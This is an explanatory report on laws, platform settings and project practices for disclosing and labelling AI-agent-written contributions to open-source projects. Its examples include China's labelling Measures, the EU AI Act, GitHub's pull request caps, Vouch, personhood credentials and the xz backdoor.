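China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Four government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which providers put in a file's metadata.

They differ from the European and Californian laws in creating duties at every step:

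- The AI provider adds an implicit label with details such as its name or code and a number for the content. Some services, including ones that write text in the manner of a person, also need an explicit label.
- A platform that distributes content checks the metadata. It labels the content as AI-generated if it finds an implicit label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform merely detects signs of AI.
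- A user who publishes AI-generated content through such a platform declares it and uses the platform's labelling function.

The user's duty comes closest to requiring Ana to label her own fix. It has no exception for hobbyists and isn't limited to commercial deception or matters of public interest.

It is unclear whether the Measures cover code. They define the content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information generated with AI, without mentioning or excluding source code. They also don't specify whether a code-hosting site counts as a platform that distributes content. Implicit labels would be awkward because a plain source file has no metadata field like an image file's, so the provider would have to put the label in a comment or outside the file.

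A provider may leave out the explicit label if the user asks, but it must first make the user's own labelling duties clear in an agreement, and it must keep records for at least six months. The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. Dropping a trailer while tidying a squash message, as Tom might, probably isn't malicious, even if the trailer counts as a label.

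The Measures set no fines of their own. The cyberspace, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities deal with violations under other laws, so the penalty depends on which law applies.

### The duties on each route

The table shows how GitHub's terms, the EU Act and the Chinese Measures apply to the four versions of Ana's fix. California's laws require no label on any of them. The EU column follows William Fry's reading for the agent's messages and descriptions. The last column assumes that the Measures cover code, the agent and the hosting site, and that Ana and Tom are in China.

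| Route | GitHub's terms | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Nobody must label; GitHub labels Copilot anyway | GitHub must make clear to Tom that he is dealing with an AI, and mark the text Copilot writes | The provider adds an implicit label; Ana declares the fix; the platform labels it |
| Marked local | Nobody | Anthropic must mark the text Claude Code writes, but not the code | As above; Claude's trailer may not be enough |
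| Unmarked local | Nobody | The same duty on Anthropic; none on Ana | As above; Ana must still declare the fix |
| Squashed | Nobody | The same duty on Anthropic; none on Tom to keep the trailer | As above; Tom must not maliciously remove a label |

On the three local routes, nobody in the table has to tell Tom that an agent wrote the code, except in China. Tom's project can still require Ana to disclose it. If she breaks that rule on GitHub, she probably isn't violating GitHub's terms.

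### When the parties are in different countries

The AI Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. Being based in California therefore doesn't exempt Anthropic from the marking duty, and the EU can fine it because it does business there.

The law is harder to enforce against an individual operator. Someone who assembles an agent from open-source parts and runs it in the EU under their own name may count as its provider and have a provider's duties. If they live in Brazil and Tom knows them only as lobster-fixer, a German authority would have to identify them and then find a way to collect a fine abroad.

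The other laws define their territorial scope differently. California's bot law depends on where the recipient is, so whether it applies could change when a maintainer moves into or out of the state. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and Chinese authorities can order technical measures against foreign services that break them. A commit's metadata includes a time zone but not a legal residence, so Tom usually can't tell which law applies to a contributor.

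Platform terms avoid much of this difficulty because they bind every account holder, wherever they live. GitHub already requires users to comply with all applicable laws, so if the Chinese Measures oblige a contributor to declare AI-generated code, failing to do so also breaches GitHub's terms. GitHub could also require all users to label agents, after giving the 30 days' notice it promises for important changes. That requirement wouldn't cover kernel patches sent by email or projects that run their own servers.

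## Enforcing rules against contributors who do not disclose

Neither GitHub's terms nor European law requires Ana to tell Tom about her agent. If Tom's project requires disclosure, he has to enforce the rule himself. He can refuse her code and block her account, but he can't inspect her laptop. How much he can achieve depends largely on why she didn't disclose the agent.

### Four kinds of contributor

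Willing contributors disclose their use of AI when a project asks. They leave the commit trailer on and fill in the disclosure form, so these marks identify their work well. Sanctions can't improve their behaviour, but they can discourage disclosure. If a maintainer closes three disclosed pull requests without reading them, the contributor may not disclose AI use in the fourth.

Careless contributors haven't read the rule, or think their use of AI was too minor to mention. The agent's default commit trailer often discloses it for them, and a question in the pull request form catches some of the rest. A reminder is probably enough for careless contributors. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work. Contributors disclosed AI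 use at the outset in 13.9% of cases and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%, or about 28 pull requests. The study doesn't report how many contributors were asked, so the 1.6% doesn't show how often asking works.

Some contributors know the rule but don't disclose that they used an agent, because disclosure could lead to a slower review or a refusal. They turn off the commit trailer that names the agent, but they may overlook another trace, such as a link to the agent's session. If there is no trace, a maintainer can only go by the writing style, which may justify a question but doesn't prove anything. The threat of a ban works mainly on regular contributors, who have a reputation to lose. For others, it may work better to reduce the risk that disclosure leads to a delay or refusal.

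Malicious contributors want to get harmful code merged or build a reputation they can exploit later. Identifying agents offers little protection against them, because they can remove every mark an agent leaves or write the code by hand. If a project bans their account, they can open another. Projects need careful review, limited permissions and checks on their releases, whoever wrote the code.

Tom usually can't tell which kind of contributor he is dealing with, because a missing disclosure looks the same whatever the reason. So it makes sense to start by asking.

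### What maintainers do now

Projects most often enforce their AI rules by closing the pull request. Closing pull requests and banning users account for more than two thirds of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues found in projects' AI policies. The database project rqlite, for example, warns that anything resembling AI slop "may be closed without comment".

In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers closed 90.0% of the closed pull requests themselves and bots closed 5.9%. The pull requests that were never merged stayed open for a median of about six hours. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, although 339 of these came from two projects, Hugging Face's transformers library and the Python library click. Many of the reasons they did give concerned quality, such as changes that made no sense (122 cases) or failed to fix the problem (64). They cited an agent's own mark in only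 seven cases, while in 117 cases their only reason was that the work looked AI-generated.

These figures cover only work that maintainers labeled as slop, which was found in 76 of the 10,000 repositories searched. The sample doesn't include undisclosed agent work that looked fine.

Maintainers can also ask the author to explain the change. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and 67% said they were likely to require contributors to show that they understood their submissions. Maintainers of the testing tool Vitest use a simpler check. They label suspected agent submissions "maybe automated", and these close after three days unless a real person responds.

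For the leap-year fix, Tom might ask Ana what her code does in 2100, which is divisible by four but isn't a leap year. A good answer would show that she understands the fix, but it wouldn't show that she wrote it. If an agent wrote it and she checked it carefully, she would still pass, and that may be enough for Tom. But she could also paste his question into the agent and send back the reply. Afroz and colleagues recommend such questions but leave open how quickly agents will learn to get past them.

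Bans are more severe, and some projects define the offence so that they don't have to prove AI use. The JavaScript project Oxc bans people who repeatedly submit low-quality work. The Requests project permanently bans accounts that behave like bots, for example by opening pull requests in bulk, "whether they belong to a human or not". The terminal program Ghostty adds people who submit bad AI work to a public list that blocks their future contributions and that other projects may use.

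Other rules limit newcomers. Mypy, a tool for checking Python code, closes pull requests from new contributors if a model generated most of the work with little human input. The Kilo Code project, which develops a coding agent, asks contributors, especially new ones, to keep no more than three pull requests open at once.

Because of these limits, a project can lose future maintainers. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) describes an essay from the Zig project that treats reviewing someone's first pull request as an investment in a possible long-term contributor. If an agent did the work, the reviewer spends the same time and learns less about the person. Zig bans AI for everyone, while six other projects, including LLVM and Firefox, reserve their easiest tasks for newcomers.

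Projects are already merging a smaller share of newcomers' pull requests. Afroz and colleagues used data from 294 projects to predict what share of pull requests from one-time contributors would be merged in 2025 if earlier patterns continued. The actual merge rate was 18.18% lower than predicted, at roughly 41% instead of 50%. The study can't show whether the pull requests were worse or the maintainers stricter.

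### The open-tv dispute

Sometimes a maintainer and a contributor disagree about how a change was written, and nobody can settle the matter. For example, the maintainer of the media player open-tv closed pull request 397, a 95-file change, as probably AI-generated, but the contributor admitted only to using autocompletion.

The pull request's size is the best evidence for the maintainer's view. The median pull request in Raskin and colleagues' collection adds 33 lines, and 95% of the pull requests in it change no more than about 1,600. Pull request 397, with 8,770 added lines, would be exceptionally large even among suspected AI slop. But a person can also produce a change of that size by working for months, reformatting old files or copying in a library. Many users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but that doesn't mean they knew how the contributor had worked.

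The contributor's statement is also hard to interpret. Modern autocompletion can suggest whole functions, so someone could accept thousands of lines of suggested code and truthfully deny using an agent.

The maintainer didn't have to resolve any of this to close the request. Fredolx reports in *Fred TV (Formerly Open TV)* developing the project alone and unpaid for two years. One volunteer can reasonably decline to review 95 files, whoever wrote them, without accusing anyone. Banning the contributor for lying would have required much better evidence.

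### Wrongful accusations

Contributors protested in 4.1% of the cases Raskin and colleagues studied, or about 73 pull requests. Some denied using AI, while others questioned the decision, asked the maintainer to reopen the request or became abusive. The study doesn't establish who was right, but Raskin and colleagues warn that maintainers may mistake a beginner's poor work for AI output. People who feel wrongly accused may leave without protesting, so 4.1% isn't an estimate of how often maintainers are wrong.

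Confirmed cases of contributors being wrongly accused of using AI are hard to find, partly because the accused can rarely prove that they didn't use it. There seems to be no published count.

People writing in a second language may be at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors of AI-written prose on 91 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays. Those were early detectors, and essays differ from pull requests, so the figure doesn't apply directly, but the study does show that a detector can mistake limited vocabulary for machine writing.

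Detectors for pull requests and commits learn more from the prose than from the code, so they might flag hand-written code because a model translated its description. This could happen to a developer in Brazil who fixes a bug by hand, writes the description in Portuguese and has a model translate it.

Projects differ on whether contributors may use AI to help with their writing. Cookiecutter Django's *Generative AI* accepts its use for help with writing comments, "especially in a non-native language". Robles and German name seven projects, including NumPy and Matplotlib, that permit disclosed AI code but prohibit AI-written issue descriptions. At those projects, someone with poor English may not use an agent to write a bug report, even though a fluent speaker may use one for programming. A maintainer in the Hacker News discussion *Maintainers, do LLM-only users often clutter your issues/PRs?*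 says AI-written text makes "a terrible first impression", but tries to remember that its author may not be fluent.

Few projects offer any form of appeal. Electron's bot invites contributors to resubmit if they think it closed their work by mistake. The bot for Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks anyone who is human and tested the change to add a screenshot or video. By contrast, Brethorst (2025), writing for the Open Transit Software Foundation, reserves the right to close any pull request that "looks or feels" AI-generated and refuses to debate the decision. The same post tells people who use AI to delete redundant comments and make the result look like their own code. Anyone who follows that advice is less likely to have a pull request closed under the rule, whether or not they disclose their AI use.

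GitHub also lets maintainers archive a pull request. According to Main Branch, archiving locks the request and hides it from everyone except the repository's administrators. Maintainers have good reasons to hide spam, but archiving also prevents a wrongly accused contributor from pointing to the work or the discussion.

The strength of the evidence should match the harm that a mistake would do. If Tom closes a pull request, Ana may lose an afternoon's work, so he can reasonably act on a suspicion. An entry on a public list could affect how other projects treat her. Before adding one, he should have firmer evidence, such as a link to an agent's session that contradicts what she told him. She should also have a way to get the entry corrected.

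### Vetting people with Vouch

Some maintainers now decide who may contribute instead of trying to judge how each change was made. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp and the creator of Ghostty, released a tool for this called Vouch in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), people can't contribute until someone vouches for them, and a project can also block people by denouncing them.

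If Tom installed Vouch, it would keep the approved and blocked usernames in a text file in his repository. When Ana opened a pull request, an automated job would check the file for her username and could close the request if her name wasn't there. She might then introduce herself in a discussion thread. If Tom replied with the command that vouches for her, the job would add her to the file and she could try again.

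Hashimoto says, in an explanation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that the effort of preparing a change used to filter out people with no understanding of the project, and that AI has removed that filter. Each project sets its own standard for vouching. One maintainer might want a conversation first, while another might approve anyone who asks politely.

Projects can also combine their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. In rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, a developer describes collecting the public lists and scoring each user, giving more weight to approval by popular projects. The developer hopes to use the scores to approve contributors automatically. Automatic approval would save newcomers from introducing themselves repeatedly, but sharing scores would also spread one maintainer's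 hasty approval or unfair denouncement to projects that know nothing about the person.

### GitHub's contribution limits

In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with write access, according to its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). In June it added a cap on how many pull requests each user without write access may have open in a repository. Maintainers can exempt trusted people, and drafts don't count, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Since August, organisations have been able to set one cap for all their repositories. Projects can also restrict who opens issues, as Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports.

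The cap works without identifying agents. Pull requests that an agent opens for Ana count towards her limit, whether or not the agent uses her login. But the cap applies to each repository separately, so an operator can still send a single pull request to each of several hundred projects. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* says the company is exploring ways to close this gap.

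The right limit on open pull requests per user depends on the project. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, chose 20 for GRASS, a mapping and geographic analysis program, to avoid troubling regular contributors. Choinière exempted nobody, partly so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a trusted contributor's account. According to GitHub's description, however, it wouldn't apply if that account had write access.

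There is little evidence that these controls work. GitHub quotes maintainers of AutoGPT, Homebrew and OpenClaw, who welcome the cap but give no figures. Raskin and colleagues' data include 342 flagged pull requests in May, 327 in June and 335 in July, with no obvious drop after the cap arrived in mid-June. This is a poor test, because the study doesn't record which projects had set a cap. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of Vouch either.

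Any such measurement should include the effect on newcomers. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) asks whether a project's community can renew itself if its maintainers no longer depend on outside contributions. A project that turns off pull requests will receive less slop, but it may not discover for years that nobody is ready to replace its maintainers.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, which the holder can use without revealing a name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed the idea for online services in general. In outline, it could work like this on GitHub:

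1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that Ana is a real person and hasn't already received a credential. It might examine her passport or scan her iris.
2. Ana's phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it in a concealed form, so it never learns the number itself.
3. When Ana opens a GitHub account, her phone combines the secret with GitHub's address to compute a pseudonym.
4. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces GitHub that the pseudonym comes from a number the issuer signed, without revealing the number.

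The pseudonym is:

$$n=H(s,\text{"github.com"})$$

Here s is Ana's secret and H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is impractical to reverse. If she tries to open a second account, her phone will produce the same pseudonym and GitHub can refuse the request. GitLab would get a different pseudonym because its address is different, so the two companies couldn't match her accounts by comparing pseudonyms.

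Each issuer can limit a person only to one of its own credentials, so if GitHub accepted five issuers that didn't compare records, Ana could obtain five. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, mentions iris patterns as one way to establish uniqueness, and some people will understandably refuse to have theirs scanned.

No major code-hosting site appears to require these credentials, so there is no evidence of their effect on open source. Maintainers don't seem eager for them. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 39% said they were likely to base trust on verified identity or endorsement, while 63% said they were likely to require disclosure.

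### What vetting would have done about xz

The xz backdoor is a hard test for any system that relies on trusting people. Lasse Collin had maintained the compression tool xz largely alone. In 2022, several little-known accounts complained that he was too slow and urged him to take on another maintainer. Many investigators suspect these accounts were working with Jia Tan, who had been sending useful patches since 2021 and was publishing releases by 2023.

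In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in binary test files. The script that activated it was in the archives that Linux distributions download, but not in the Git repository, where other developers were more likely to look. The code could have let its makers into many servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that SSH logins took about half a second longer than usual.

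Vouch would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Collin had good reason to vouch for someone who had helped him for two years. GitHub's cap doesn't apply to people with write access, which Jia Tan had. A personhood credential would have confirmed only that at least one person was behind Jia Tan, which was probably true. If the project's mailing list had checked credentials, the pressure campaign might have been harder, because each fake supporter would have needed a separate one.

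Trust can even make an attack easier by making reviewers less careful. In *How do you deal with AI generated PRs?*, a discussion on the forum of the data-cleaning tool OpenRefine, a reviewer admits to only skimming a pull request that came from an established contributor and changed test code in a peripheral part of the program. Jia Tan was also an established contributor and hid the malicious code among test files.

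Comparing the release archive with the repository could have exposed the extra script. If a hosted service had built the release directly from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the repository, where others could see it. Both measures work the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Much more often, an honest, verified person runs an agent. Ana could get a credential, earn Tom's approval and then submit only Claude Code's work under her own name. She would pass every check, because the checks establish who she is, not how she made the change.

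Vetting can still limit volume. If Tom capped each account at three open pull requests, an operator with 50 accounts could have 150 open in his repository. If each person could have only one account, the same operator could have three. A ban would also be hard to evade, which would make the threat of one more serious. Tom still wouldn't know whether an agent had written the three pull requests.

### Who should have to label the work

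A duty to label agents' work could fall on the contributor, the project, the platform or the company that provides the agent. The last column is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without contacting a provider.

| Who has the duty | What to check | How a breach would come to light | Main cost | Open-weight model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | The disclosure with each contribution | Leftover marks, contradictory answers or a confession | Little effort, but possibly a slower review | The duty still applies, but no company has a record of the use |
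| Project | Whether it asks about AI and keeps the answer | Comparing pull requests with the merged commits | Volunteers' time | The project knows only what the contributor tells it |
| Platform | Whether agents use their own credentials and carry a label | Analysing logins and patterns of activity | Monitoring everyone, with some false alarms | An agent with its user's login can look like the user |
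| Provider | Whether the agent marks its work | Running the agent and inspecting the result | Engineering work and annoyed customers | The user can remove the mark from the software |

Contributors are the obvious people to make responsible for disclosure because they know whether they used an agent. This duty is almost no burden if honest disclosure brings no penalty, and it gives a maintainer grounds to act on catching someone lying. But maintainers would catch few of the contributors who say nothing and remove the signs of an agent's work, so the rule works mainly on people who are willing to follow it.

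A project's duty would be smaller. Tom would have to include the question in his pull request form and keep the answer when he merged the code. Anyone could audit this on a public project by picking 100 pull requests that disclose an agent and checking how many of the resulting commits still do. The audit would reveal labels lost in squash merges, but not those that contributors never supplied. A legal duty would also burden volunteers who give their software away, and some might refuse outside contributions to avoid it.

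Platforms have information that Tom lacks, such as which token an agent used and how many projects an account contacted in an hour. They could require agents to use registered applications, and then label whatever those applications submit. But GitHub would have to infer from behaviour that an agent was using a personal login, and a developer's harmless backup script might behave in much the same way. It would also have to monitor millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

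Providers are the easiest to inspect because there are relatively few of them. An inspector could give each company's agent 20 small programming tasks and check the commits for a trailer. This would reliably reveal an agent that didn't add trailers by default, but not how many customers deleted them afterwards. A provider can't stop someone from editing a commit message on their own computer.

A default mark would help most with careless contributors, who rarely change settings. It would also save willing contributors from writing a disclosure, provided that the project accepts the mark's format and doesn't remove the mark. The European marking duty already falls on providers, but it doesn't cover code.

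None of these duties fully covers open-weight models. The program that runs the agent, not the model, normally adds the trailer, so contributions made with an open-weight model inside a commercial agent may still be marked. If the agent is open source too, its user can delete the line of code that adds the trailer. A watermark offers little more protection, because the person running the model also controls the step that would insert it. Setting this up takes some skill and a capable computer, which will deter most careless contributors but not a determined attacker.
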